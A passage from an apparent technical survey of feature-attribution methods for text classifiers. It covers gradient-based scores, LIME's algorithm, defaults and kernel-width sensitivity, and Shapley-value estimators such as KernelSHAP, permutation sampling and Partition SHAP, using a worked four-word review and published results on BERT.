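Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient's L2 norm, the lowest from gradient times input and one in between from integrated gradients. This may be partly because the norm drops the sign, so a token that pushes strongly against the predicted class can rank first by the norm and last by a method that keeps the sign.

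Two invented words with two-number embeddings show how the rule changes both signs and ranks:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| witty | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The L2 norm ranks "warm" first, while the other two rules rank "witty" first and give "warm" opposite signs. The norm is the steepest slope in any direction, so it measures how sensitive the output is to the token. The dot product of gradient and embedding, known as gradient times input, measures how fast the output changes as the embedding shrinks towards zero. The sum measures the effect of raising every number in the embedding equally, which corresponds to no obvious edit of the text. The mean is the sum divided by a constant, so it gives the same ranking.

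Experiments confirm that the mean performs poorly. On BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient's L2 norm reached a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations, while the mean never exceeded 0.46. They blame the mean for the 12–13% accuracy that Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported when looking for single planted words. On the recurrent network, however, the norm reached only about 0.5 in six combinations, while gradient times input found every single planted token. A rule that works on one architecture therefore needs testing again on another.

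Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, multiplied gradients by embeddings and then took either the mean or the L2 norm of the products. The mean is the dot product divided by a constant, so it gives the same ranking as ordinary gradient times input. For a transformer judging whether one sentence follows from another, the mean scored 0.364 on a combination of five quality measures and the norm scored 0.796. One of the five measures was agreement with human highlights, so the gap is not purely a difference in faithfulness.

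For integrated gradients, adding up the contributions of a token's embedding dimensions preserves the sum check. Zhang and colleagues square the contributions before adding them, which removes the signs and breaks the check. For plain gradients, researchers can save the full vectors and report both the norm and the dot product without recomputing the gradients. LIME and Shapley scores have signs and the norm does not, so the norm should be compared with their absolute values.

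### Attention weights and random scores

Attention weights are another candidate that takes little compute, but researchers dispute their value as explanations. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in which the weights corresponded only weakly and inconsistently to feature importance. They also cite a reply that the attention layer cannot be judged apart from the rest of the model. A comparison may include attention weights as a method to test, but not as a standard for judging the others.

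A random attribution gives each word a number drawn without looking at the model. If a method scores no higher than this baseline, the test provides no evidence that the method works. Test scores can be hard to interpret without the baseline. In the transformer results of Atanasova and colleagues, a sampled Shapley method scored 0.479 on sentence pairs and 0.481 on film reviews. Random attributions scored 0.201 on the sentence pairs but 0.517 on the reviews, so the Shapley method did better than random on the sentence pairs and worse on the reviews. Leave-one-out scored lower still on the reviews, at 0.323.

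A method that scores below random on one test can still be useful. Deleting the top-ranked word of the four-word review lowers the output by 0.10 with leave-one-out, by 0 with integrated gradients and by 0.025 on average with random scores. Deleting the top three words lowers it by 0.10, 0.36 and 0.165 respectively. Integrated gradients scores below random when one word is deleted, and leave-one-out does when three are, so the random control should be run at every number of deleted words.

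One random draw can do well or badly by luck, especially on short texts, so the control needs an average and a range over many draws. A method can also beat the control and still be wrong most of the time. The short reviews used by Bastings and colleagues averaged 20 tokens, so a random ranking would put a single planted token first about one time in 20. Gradient times input on BERT did so 29% of the time, well above chance, but in most reviews it still ranked another token above the one that determined the label.

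## Running LIME on text

A LIME attribution is the list of coefficients in its linear surrogate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method to explain the predictions of any classifier. One classifier in the paper separates posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. ContextCite and MExGen later adapted the approach to generated text.

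### The algorithm

For a text with m distinct words, LIME takes six steps:

1. It draws a number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to m equally likely, then picks that many words at random. The resulting mask has a 0 for each removed word and a 1 for each kept word. LIME repeats this thousands of times.
2. It builds the text for each mask, calls the model and records the model score y.
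3. It gives each mask a weight π, which is higher the closer the mask is to the full text.
4. It selects the words that will appear in the explanation, up to a set maximum.
5. It fits the surrogate b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, where z is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The fit minimises the sum of π × (y − surrogate's prediction)² over all masks, plus a ridge penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients.
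6. It reports the coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on.

The weight in step 3 depends only on how many words remain. A mask that keeps k of m words has a cosine similarity of √(k/m) to the all-ones mask, so its cosine distance is D = 1 − √(k/m). The weight is exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. A small ν limits the fit to nearly complete texts, and increasing it raises the weight of heavily cut texts until they count almost as much as the original.

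A coefficient is an estimated change in the model score. LIME's README subtracts the coefficients of "Host" and "NNTP", 0.14 and 0.11, from a probability of 0.58 to predict the probability without those words. (The result is 0.33, although the README prints 0.31.)

### The defaults for text

The reference pages of the LIME package list these defaults for text:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Samples | 5,000, including the full text |
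| Distance | cosine |
| Kernel width | 25 |
| Repeated words | one unit for all copies |
| Words in the explanation | at most 10 |
| Word selection | forward selection for up to 6 words, largest weights for more |
| Regression | ridge |

The kernel width is easy to misread. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain that the code multiplies the cosine distance D by 100, so a width of 25 means ν = 0.25 and a weight of exp(−D²/(2ν²)) = exp(−8D²). The 2016 paper writes the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), without the 2. The 2 comes from a square root in the code, which also appears in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, a wrapper that applies LIME to time series. Anyone who codes the published formula with a width of 0.25 gets exp(−16D²), a narrower kernel.

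LIME's default kernel is not very local. Whatever the text's length, a version missing a quarter of its words has a weight of 0.87, and one missing half has a weight of 0.50. For a long text, versions missing more than half the words account for about 18% of the total weight. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of distribution for the altered texts as defining the local neighbourhood, and want researchers to report it.

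Other packages implement LIME with different settings. Interpreto draws 100 altered texts by default, removes words with a probability of 0.5 and explains logits. If it removes each word independently, it will remove fewer than three words from a 20-word sentence in about one draw in 5,000, compared with one in ten for the original package. ELI5 uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight unless the user sets a kernel width. Anyone comparing methods therefore needs to report the implementation and its version as well as the method.

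Two defaults should change before LIME is compared with other methods. LIME scores at most ten words by default, so the selection setting should be "none", which keeps every word. It also leaves punctuation in place when it deletes a word, so the function that calls the model has to remove stray commas if the other methods do. That function can return log-odds instead of probabilities, since LIME fits whatever numbers it receives.

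### The four-word review

The review "Brilliant, superb, wonderful, funny" has only 16 masks, so a regression can use each of them once. With the default kernel, their weights are:

| Words kept | Masks | Distance D | Weight of each mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.134 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.293 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0003 |

Without a ridge penalty, the regression gives each word of praise about 0.022 and "funny" about 0.098. The words of praise score low because removing them matters only when all three are gone. This happens in two of the 16 masks, the empty text and "funny" alone, which together have only 1.7% of the total weight, so the regression is fitted almost entirely to texts that still contain at least one word of praise.

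The package samples the masks unevenly because it first draws the number of words to remove. For this review, a quarter of its samples are the empty text, while the full text appears only once in 5,000. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients approach 0.036 for each word of praise and 0.107 for "funny". Weighting the 16 masks equally gives 0.09 and 0.10 instead. "Funny" ranks first in all three calculations, but its lead over "superb" ranges from about 11% to more than fourfold.

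LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to a fixed total. With the package's sampling, they add up to 0.21, less than half of the 0.46 drop in the model's score when all four words are removed.

### What theory guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME for text. They studied the default implementation without word selection, and treated the ridge penalty as zero because it is small compared with the total for 5,000 samples. They proved that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings.

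These values are linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its limiting LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. This helps explain the result for "funny". The classifier adds 0.10 for "funny" and, separately, 0.36 if any word of praise is present. The first part gives "funny" exactly 0.10. With the package's sampling, the second part gives each word of praise 0.036 but also gives "funny" 0.007, even though it doesn't depend on that word. The surrogate cannot represent "any of these three words", and some of the resulting error ends up in the coefficient for "funny".

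For rules based on the presence of words, the results are mostly reassuring. If the model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. If the rule requires p words to be present, the approximations for long texts and wide kernels imply a coefficient of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) for each of them, or 0.5 each for two words and 0.3 each for three. The other words get coefficients near zero.

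Mardaoui and Garreau also tested a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". By the same approximations, "food" gets a coefficient of roughly 0.7, and the other two words get roughly 0.2 each. Across 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients matched the theory's exact predictions. Deleting "about" from the full review changes nothing while "food" is present, so the 0.2 for "about" does not measure the effect of that deletion.

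The linear models in the analysis use TF-IDF, which scores a word by its frequency in the text and its rarity in the whole collection. LIME's coefficient for each word is roughly 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient in the linear model and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because the vector of TF-IDF values is rescaled to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel, but its result closely matched 100 LIME runs at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words.

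None of this guarantees a good explanation of a transformer. The theorem that the coefficients settle on fixed values covers any bounded model that takes a TF-IDF vector as input, but stable coefficients can still describe the model badly. The detailed results cover only word-presence rules and linear models.

### Kernel width and ranking

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width, ν, and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one example, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative when ν is about 0.1 and positive when ν is above 0.2. ELI5's documentation also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

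In the four-word review, the width determines which word comes first. These are the large-sample coefficients under the package's sampling, without a ridge penalty:

| Kernel width in the package | Each word of praise | "Funny" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 25 (default) | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 50 | 0.094 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.132 | 0.131 |
| No distance weighting | 0.144 | 0.136 |

At a width of 10, LIME reproduces the leave-one-out scores. As the width grows, texts with no praise get more weight in the regression, and the words of praise overtake "funny" at a width of about 95. Every row is a correct regression on the same 16 outputs, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. The right width depends on the question. A narrow width suits questions about small edits to the full text, while a wide one suits questions about effects across all degrees of deletion. Running LIME at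 half and at twice the chosen width shows whether the top words depend on that choice.

### Poor fit and seed noise

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even near the text. They propose measuring the surrogate's fit on the sampled texts and showing it to the user. The package returns R², which is the share of the weighted variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. It also returns the surrogate's prediction for the full text.

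For the review, R² is only about 0.49 with the package's sampling. The surrogate predicts 0.995 for the full text, where the model outputs 0.96, and 0.78 for the empty text, where the model outputs 0.50. It also predicts that removing all three words of praise will lower the score by 0.11, but the actual drop is 0.36. A user who added up the coefficients, following the README's example for "Host" and "NNTP", would badly underestimate the effect of this edit.

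R² can also be misleadingly high, because LIME computes it on the same masks it used to fit the surrogate. With 30 masks and 28 words, a nearly unpenalised regression can closely fit almost any set of model outputs. Computing R² on a few hundred new masks, drawn with the same rule, gives a fairer measure.

Seed noise is closely related to poor fit. If the model score were exactly linear in the presence of words, two sets of masks would give the same coefficients, apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty. When the surrogate fits badly, its errors depend on the masks drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights samples by closeness. This weighting reduces the influence of distant texts, but two random draws will still differ.

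The three words of praise are interchangeable, so any difference between their LIME scores is noise, and no number of samples will put them in a stable order. The standard deviation of the difference between two of their scores is about 0.0008 with 5,000 samples and about 0.0055 with 100. "Funny" scores 0.07 higher than the three, so LIME will almost always rank it first with either number of samples.

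Using few samples also shrinks the coefficients, because the ridge penalty stays the same size while the total weight of the samples falls with their number. At 100 samples, a penalty of 1 lowers the expected coefficients to roughly 0.025 for each word of praise and 0.09 for "funny". Averaging over many seeds removes the noise but not this shrinkage. A comparison that uses few samples should therefore reduce the penalty in proportion to their number.

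### Repeated words

By default, LIME removes all copies of a word together and gives them one coefficient. Suppose that in "not dull, but not funny" the first "not" raises the positive score by 0.20 and the second lowers it by 0.20. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so LIME gives "not" a coefficient of zero, although each copy has a large effect.

The documentation recommends treating each word position as a separate unit when the classifier uses word order, as any transformer does. Setting the option `bow` to false does this, but it also makes the package replace each hidden word with "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. The `mask_string` option sets a different replacement. An empty string deletes the word, and the model's own mask token makes LIME comparable with other methods that use placeholders.

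### Choosing the number of samples

The theorem by Mardaoui and Garreau gives a sufficient number of samples, but that number is too large to use in practice. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²). At the default width ν, the second factor alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Far fewer samples are enough, and a pilot run is needed to find out how many.

For texts of up to about ten distinct words, sampling is unnecessary. Ten words have 1,024 masks, about a fifth of the default 5,000 samples, so the researcher can call the model once per mask and multiply each mask's kernel weight by its probability under LIME's sampling rule. For longer texts, the following procedure works:

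1. Take 20 to 50 texts that cover the range of lengths in the full test set, and fix every setting except the seed.
2. Run LIME with 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 samples, using at least five seeds for each.
3. For every pair of seeds, record the overlap in the top five words, Kendall's τ for the whole ranking and the typical difference in a word's score.
4. Choose the smallest number of samples at which seed noise is well below the differences that the comparison needs to detect. If the question is whether LIME and a Shapley method choose the same top five words, two LIME runs should choose nearly the same five.
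5. Check that the average coefficients have also stopped moving, since the ridge penalty can shrink them even when the seeds agree.
6. Confirm the choice on new texts, then report the number of samples, the number of seeds and the remaining noise.

Noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many calls. If two words keep swapping ranks after several increases in the number of samples, they should count as tied. Storing the model's output for each text also saves calls, because LIME often draws the same mask again. For the four-word review, 5,000 samples contain at most 16 different texts.

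The time this takes depends almost entirely on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, but needed about ten minutes for each prediction from an image network. To reduce the noise, S-LIME uses hypothesis tests and BayLIME uses Bayesian surrogates. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that such variants usually still feed the model texts with words missing.

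### Replacing words with a language model

LIME-LLM keeps the linear surrogate but uses a language model to replace the masked words. For each mask, the language model must leave the other words unchanged and produce fluent text. Half of the new texts should preserve the classifier's predicted label, and half should push it towards another label. For the second half, Mihaila and colleagues prefer to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and prompt the language model not to replace them with synonyms. They weight each text by the average of its word overlap with the original and the similarity of their sentence embeddings, and then fit the surrogate.

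The fixed masks address a weakness in LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, tone and syntax together, so a regression cannot separate their effects on the score.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets: SST-2 for sentiment, HateXplain for hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA for ungrammatical sentences. BERT had classified all of them correctly. LIME-LLM used 20 altered texts for each one. The scores are ROC-AUC, the probability that a word marked by human annotators ranks above an unmarked word, with 0.5 as chance:

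| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The gains over LIME are 34%, 87% and 135%. They are gains in plausibility, because the attributions were compared with what people marked as important. The paper calls them improvements in fidelity, but it doesn't test the attributions against BERT's behaviour.

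The design also favours agreement with people. Mihaila and colleagues tuned the dataset descriptions in the prompt on development texts with words marked by people for HateXplain and by a language model for the other two datasets. The language model then received the predicted label and wrote replacements meant to preserve or reverse it. The attribution may therefore partly reflect which words the language model associates with a label, even where BERT relies on something else. With only 20 altered texts, the surrogate for a 25-word sentence also has more coefficients than observations, so the ranking depends partly on the surrogate's penalty.

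The LIME baseline looks wrong. Its score of 0.255 is far below chance, so LIME consistently ranked the marked words low. One possible cause is that the package explains class 1 unless the user chooses another. In CoLA, class 1 is "acceptable", but all 50 test sentences were unacceptable. If LIME explained the wrong class, its ranking was reversed and the correct score would be 0.745, higher than LIME-LLM's. The same mistake would push LIME's score towards 0.5 on SST-2, where half the texts were positive. The paper does not report which class LIME explained, so this is only a guess.

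Mihaila and colleagues may also have used the wrong kernel width. They give LIME's default as 0.75, which comes from the package's formula for tabular data. If they passed 0.75 to the text version, a 20-word sentence with one word removed would have a weight of about 0.003 instead of 0.99, and the ridge penalty would dominate the fit.

LIME-LLM's advantage over integrated gradients is smaller and less consistent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model, LIME-LLM led on all three datasets. With GPT-4.1, it scored 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, behind integrated gradients on both. LLiMe's result on HateXplain is hard to interpret because LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the texts, probably due to the language model's safety filters.

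LIME-LLM needed one language-model call per text and took about 58 minutes for all 150 texts, while LLiMe made 3,550 calls and took 11 hours. LIME-LLM's scores can't be used as evidence of faithfulness until the method is tested against the classifier's behaviour. That test needs a LIME baseline that explains the predicted class and uses LIME's default kernel width for text.

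## Estimating Shapley values for text

LIME's kernel width, which users can change, determines whether it ranks "funny" above or below the words of praise in the four-word review. Shapley methods have no such setting, because a short list of conditions fixes the weight of every mask. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1951 to divide a group's gains among its members. In a text, the members are the units, and the gain is the model's score for the full text minus its score for the empty text.

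### The formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of unit i is the average amount by which i raises the model score when the units join the text one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Many orders have the same set S of units ahead of i, so grouping them gives a shorter sum:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, n is the number of units in the text, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the units in S come before i. For four words, the fraction is 1/4 when S is empty, 1/12 for each set of one or two words, and 1/4 for the set of three.

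"Superb" changes the score of the review only if no other word of praise is present, so S must be empty or contain only "funny". Its Shapley value is therefore 0.36 × (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.12, and the same calculation gives 0.12 for "brilliant" and "wonderful". "Funny" adds 0.10 to every set, so its value is 0.10. The four values add up to 0.46, the total gain.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, list the four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

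- Completeness: the values add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty text.
- Symmetry: two units that always make the same difference get the same value.
- Dummy: a unit that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two functions, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two.

These axioms are enough to find the review's Shapley values without the formula. Its v is the sum of three parts: a constant 0.50, 0.36 if any word of praise is present, and 0.10 if "funny" is present. By linearity, a word's Shapley value is the sum of its values in the three parts. Every word is a dummy in the constant part and gets nothing from it. "Funny" is also a dummy in the 0.36 part, which the three words of praise share equally by symmetry and completeness. The words of praise are dummies in the 0.10 part, which goes entirely to "funny".

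Leave-one-out and LIME both violate completeness on the review. LIME also gives "funny" a little credit for the part of the score that depends only on the words of praise, although the dummy axiom requires that credit to be zero.

Requiring completeness can change which word ranks first. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) treats the Banzhaf value as a close relative of the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value gives every set S the same weight and satisfies the other three axioms, but not completeness. On the review, it gives 0.09 to each word of praise and 0.10 to "funny", as does an ordinary regression on all 16 masks. These values add up to 0.37, and "funny" ranks first.

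### What the axioms leave open

The axioms take v(S) as given, so they do not specify the model score, the text units or the removal operator. In the review, "funny" ranks first when the values explain log-odds instead of probabilities, and both sets of values satisfy all four axioms.

Chen and Guo give an example in which the removal operator matters. They use FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, and define a sentence's score as the probability of positive sentiment minus the probability of negative sentiment. "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" scores about 0.94. To remove phrases, they delete "strong", replace "earnings" with "financial statement", and replace "for this quarter" with "for this year". With all three changes, the score is −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". The 0.05 measures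 the effect of writing "earnings" instead of "financial statement", so another neutral phrase could give a different number. "The company reported" gets no credit because it never changes.

Chen and Guo also prove that if a phrase scores at least as high as its replacement in every context, its Shapley value cannot be negative. This makes the sign of a Shapley value easier to trust, but only relative to the chosen replacements.

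The dummy axiom gives zero to words that never change v(S), which may not be the same words that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.90 if a text contains "York" and 0.50 otherwise, and the text is "New York". If missing words are deleted, "York" gets 0.40 and "New" gets zero. Now suppose a language model replaces missing words instead. It always restores one word if the other is present, but writes something unrelated if both are missing. Keeping either word then gives 0.90, so each gets 0.20, although the classifier never uses "New". Witter and colleagues use fixed replacement values rather than filling gaps according to context. They consider the resulting attributions easier to interpret, and v(S) takes less computation this way.

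### Sampling orders of words

An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^n masks. Permutation sampling, also called Shapley value sampling, instead draws a few orders at random, adds the words in each order and averages each word's changes in score. For the order "brilliant", "funny", "superb", "wonderful", the score goes from 0.50 to 0.86 to 0.96 and then stays there, so the four words get 0.36, 0.10, 0 and 0.

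The first word of praise in each order is credited with the whole 0.36, so the estimate for "superb" is 0.36 times the share of sampled orders in which it came first among the three. With 25 orders, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.034. The exact value for "superb" is only 0.02 higher than that for "funny", so "superb" falls below "funny" in about 22% of such runs. The estimate for "funny" is always exactly 0.10. More generally, permutation sampling gives every dummy word exactly zero, and the estimates always add up to the correct total.

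Adding n tokens one at a time in a given order produces n + 1 texts, from the empty text to the full one. Those two texts are the same for every order, so each new order takes n − 1 new model calls. Twenty-five orders for a 200-token review therefore take nearly 5,000 calls. Toolkits often have a setting for the number of "samples", which means orders for this method but single masks for KernelSHAP, so the same setting can result in very different numbers of model calls.

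### KernelSHAP: a regression with a constraint

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does. Its weights and constraint are chosen so that the coefficients are the Shapley values when the regression includes every mask. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, set out the regression and prove this equivalence. A mask that keeps s of n units has the weight

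w(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of masks that keep s units. In the four-word review, the weight is 0.25 for masks that keep one word, 0.125 for two and 0.25 for three. The formula would divide by zero for the empty and full texts, so the regression has to match both exactly. The intercept is v(∅) = 0.50, and the coefficients must add up to 0.46.

Fitting the other 14 masks with these weights gives exactly 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10. The surrogate fits poorly, predicting 0.62 for "Brilliant" alone when the model outputs 0.86. A poor fit does not make the coefficients less accurate when every mask is included. With only a sample of masks, the coefficients depend on which errors the sample contains, so a poor fit makes them noisier.

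For longer texts, KernelSHAP draws masks with probabilities proportional to their weights. A small sample can produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose the model is run on only eight versions of the review: the full text, the empty text, each word of praise on its own, and the three texts that leave out one word of praise. The regression then gives each word of praise 0.18 and "funny" −0.08, even though "funny" always raises the output by 0.10. The scores still add up to 0.46 because the constraint guarantees it, so a correct total is no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

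### Paired masks and the odd part of v

Paired sampling improves KernelSHAP by adding the complement of every sampled mask. If one text keeps only "brilliant" and "funny", the paired text keeps only "superb" and "wonderful". Musco and Witter found that pairing reduced the squared error of their estimator by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tested.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps. Any value function can be split into two parts, where S^c is the set of units that S leaves out:

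v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(S^c)] / 2

v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(S^c)] / 2

Swapping the kept and removed words reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. To see why, take a unit i and a set S without it, and let T be the set of remaining units. S and T have the same weight in the Shapley formula. In an even function, v(T with i) equals v(S), and v(T) equals v(S with i). Adding i to T therefore has the opposite effect on the score to adding i to S, and the two terms cancel.

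The Shapley formula can then be rewritten using only differences between a text and its complement:

φ_i = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S^c)]

This sum runs over the sets that contain i. For "funny", the difference is −0.26 when "funny" stands alone (0.60 with it, 0.86 without), 0.10 in each of the six sets with one or two other words, and 0.46 for the full review. The weights are 1/4 for "funny" alone, 1/12 for each of the six sets, and 1/4 for the full review, so the sum is −0.065 + 0.05 + 0.115 = 0.10. If the classifier scored "Brilliant" and "Superb, wonderful, funny" each 0.04 higher, no word's Shapley value would change.

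Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with paired masks, the regression separates into one problem for the odd part and another for the even part, so the even part cannot distort the estimates. They also cite an earlier proof that KernelSHAP with paired masks recovers the exact values if no interaction involves more than two units. "Not" and "bad" acting together would meet this condition, but the three interchangeable words of the review do not. Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because half of the masks are not independent draws.

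Permutation sampling can use the same idea by following each order with its reverse. The reverse of the order above is "wonderful", "superb", "funny", "brilliant". Averaging the results from the two orders gives "brilliant" and "wonderful" 0.18 each, "superb" 0 and "funny" 0.10. This takes eight calls, the same number as the regression that gave "funny" −0.08.

### Partition SHAP computes the Owen value

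Partition SHAP, another routine in the SHAP library, arranges the words in a tree and considers only orders that keep each branch's words together. This takes far fewer calls to the model, roughly the square of the number of words if the tree is balanced. The result is the Owen value, a different quantity from the Shapley value.

Suppose the tree for the review groups "brilliant" with "superb" and "wonderful" with "funny". Eight of the 24 orders keep both groups together. "Wonderful" is the first word of praise in four of them, and "brilliant" and "superb" in two each. "Wonderful" therefore gets 0.18, "brilliant" and "superb" get 0.09 each, and "funny" gets 0.10. The total is still 0.46, but "wonderful" gets twice as much credit as "brilliant" or "superb", even though all three words have exactly the same effect. "Brilliant" and "superb" also now rank below "funny".

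The Owen value suits a user who wants to treat phrases as units and then divide each phrase's credit among its words. A comparison should report it under its own name and include the tree that defines the phrases. Mihaila and colleagues used Partition SHAP, which computes Owen values, as the SHAP baseline in their LIME-LLM tests, so those results do not show how well Shapley values would have done.

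### Seed noise on BERT

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) published the best-known measurements of seed noise for text in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They explained BERT classifiers on 500 Yelp reviews and 500 MNLI sentence pairs, using five random seeds. They removed tokens by replacing them with padding. For every pair of runs, they computed Spearman's correlation between the two token rankings (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) and counted how many of the top five tokens the runs shared.

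| Estimator | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared top 5 | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared top 5 | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
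| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

With 200 masks, a common setting at the time, two KernelSHAP runs on a Yelp review shared only about one of their top five tokens. Comparing such a run with LIME would mostly measure noise.

On Yelp, permutation sampling scored much better on rank correlation, but it took the most time, and KernelSHAP with 8,000 masks had more top-five tokens in common between runs. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 masks did at least as well as permutation sampling on both measures in less time. Rank correlation counts every token, including the many with values close to zero, while the overlap counts only the top five, which are the tokens most users look at. The better estimator may therefore depend on whether the user needs the whole ranking or only the top of it.

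Stability fell as texts got longer, and the drop was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have large effects on a label. The longer the text, the less likely a random mask is to keep all the words of a particular phrase.

Squared error alone can also be a misleading way to judge estimates. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between KernelSHAP runs was 0.00 (to two decimals) with 25 masks, 0.82 with 200 and 0.01 with 8,000. The runs with 25 masks had the smallest difference, but their rankings were almost unrelated. One possible reason is that 25 masks are too few to determine the coefficients for a long review, so the software returns small numbers for every token. Regressions also tend to be least stable when they have about as many observations as coefficients, which could explain the peak at 200.

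Two runs can have a low rank correlation even when their estimates are good and the squared difference between them is small. Suppose one run on the four-word review gives "brilliant", "superb", "wonderful" and "funny" values of 0.121, 0.120, 0.119 and 0.100, and another gives 0.119, 0.120, 0.121 and 0.100. The mean squared difference is 0.000002, but Spearman's correlation is 0.2. The squared difference is the better guide here because the three words of praise are really tied.

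These results are now mainly of historical interest. The version of KernelSHAP that Yang and colleagues describe draws each mask independently, while the SHAP library's version and some newer estimators pair masks. Newer estimators should need fewer model calls for the same stability, but none of these studies repeated the experiment with them on long texts.

### Trained predictors of Shapley values

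A team that needs to explain one classifier's predictions on thousands of texts can train a second model to predict the Shapley values. Yang and colleagues built such a predictor from BERT, with an added layer that outputs one number per token. They trained it on values from permutation sampling with 25 orders. The predictor explains a new text in under 50 milliseconds without calling the classifier.

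The predictor's rankings correlated with those from permutation sampling at 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI. KernelSHAP's correlations on the same two datasets were 0.24 and 0.35 with 200 masks, and 0.51 and 0.60 with 2,000. FastSHAP, an earlier predictor designed for tables and images, reached only 0.18 and 0.23. Yang and colleagues had only enough GPU memory to train it with 32 masks per text, so its training targets were noisy.

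A few sampled orders did as well as the new predictor. Three orders reached a correlation of 0.60 on Yelp, and two reached 0.41 on MNLI. Combining the predictor with five orders raised the Yelp correlation only slightly, from 0.69 for five orders alone to 0.71. The predictor's advantage is therefore its speed. However, at the measured 184 seconds per text, producing training data for the 5,000 Yelp reviews that were enough for good performance would take about 255 hours on one GPU. KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks could produce about 27,500 explanations in the same time.

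A trained predictor gives the same output for a text every time, so its errors come from training rather than from random seeds at run time. When Yang and colleagues retrained it on the same data with different seeds, the rankings from two versions correlated at 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. When they used different random samples of 10% of the data, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.45. Researchers who use such a predictor should train it several times and check it against sampled values on new texts, particularly texts from a different source.

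### Estimators since 2024

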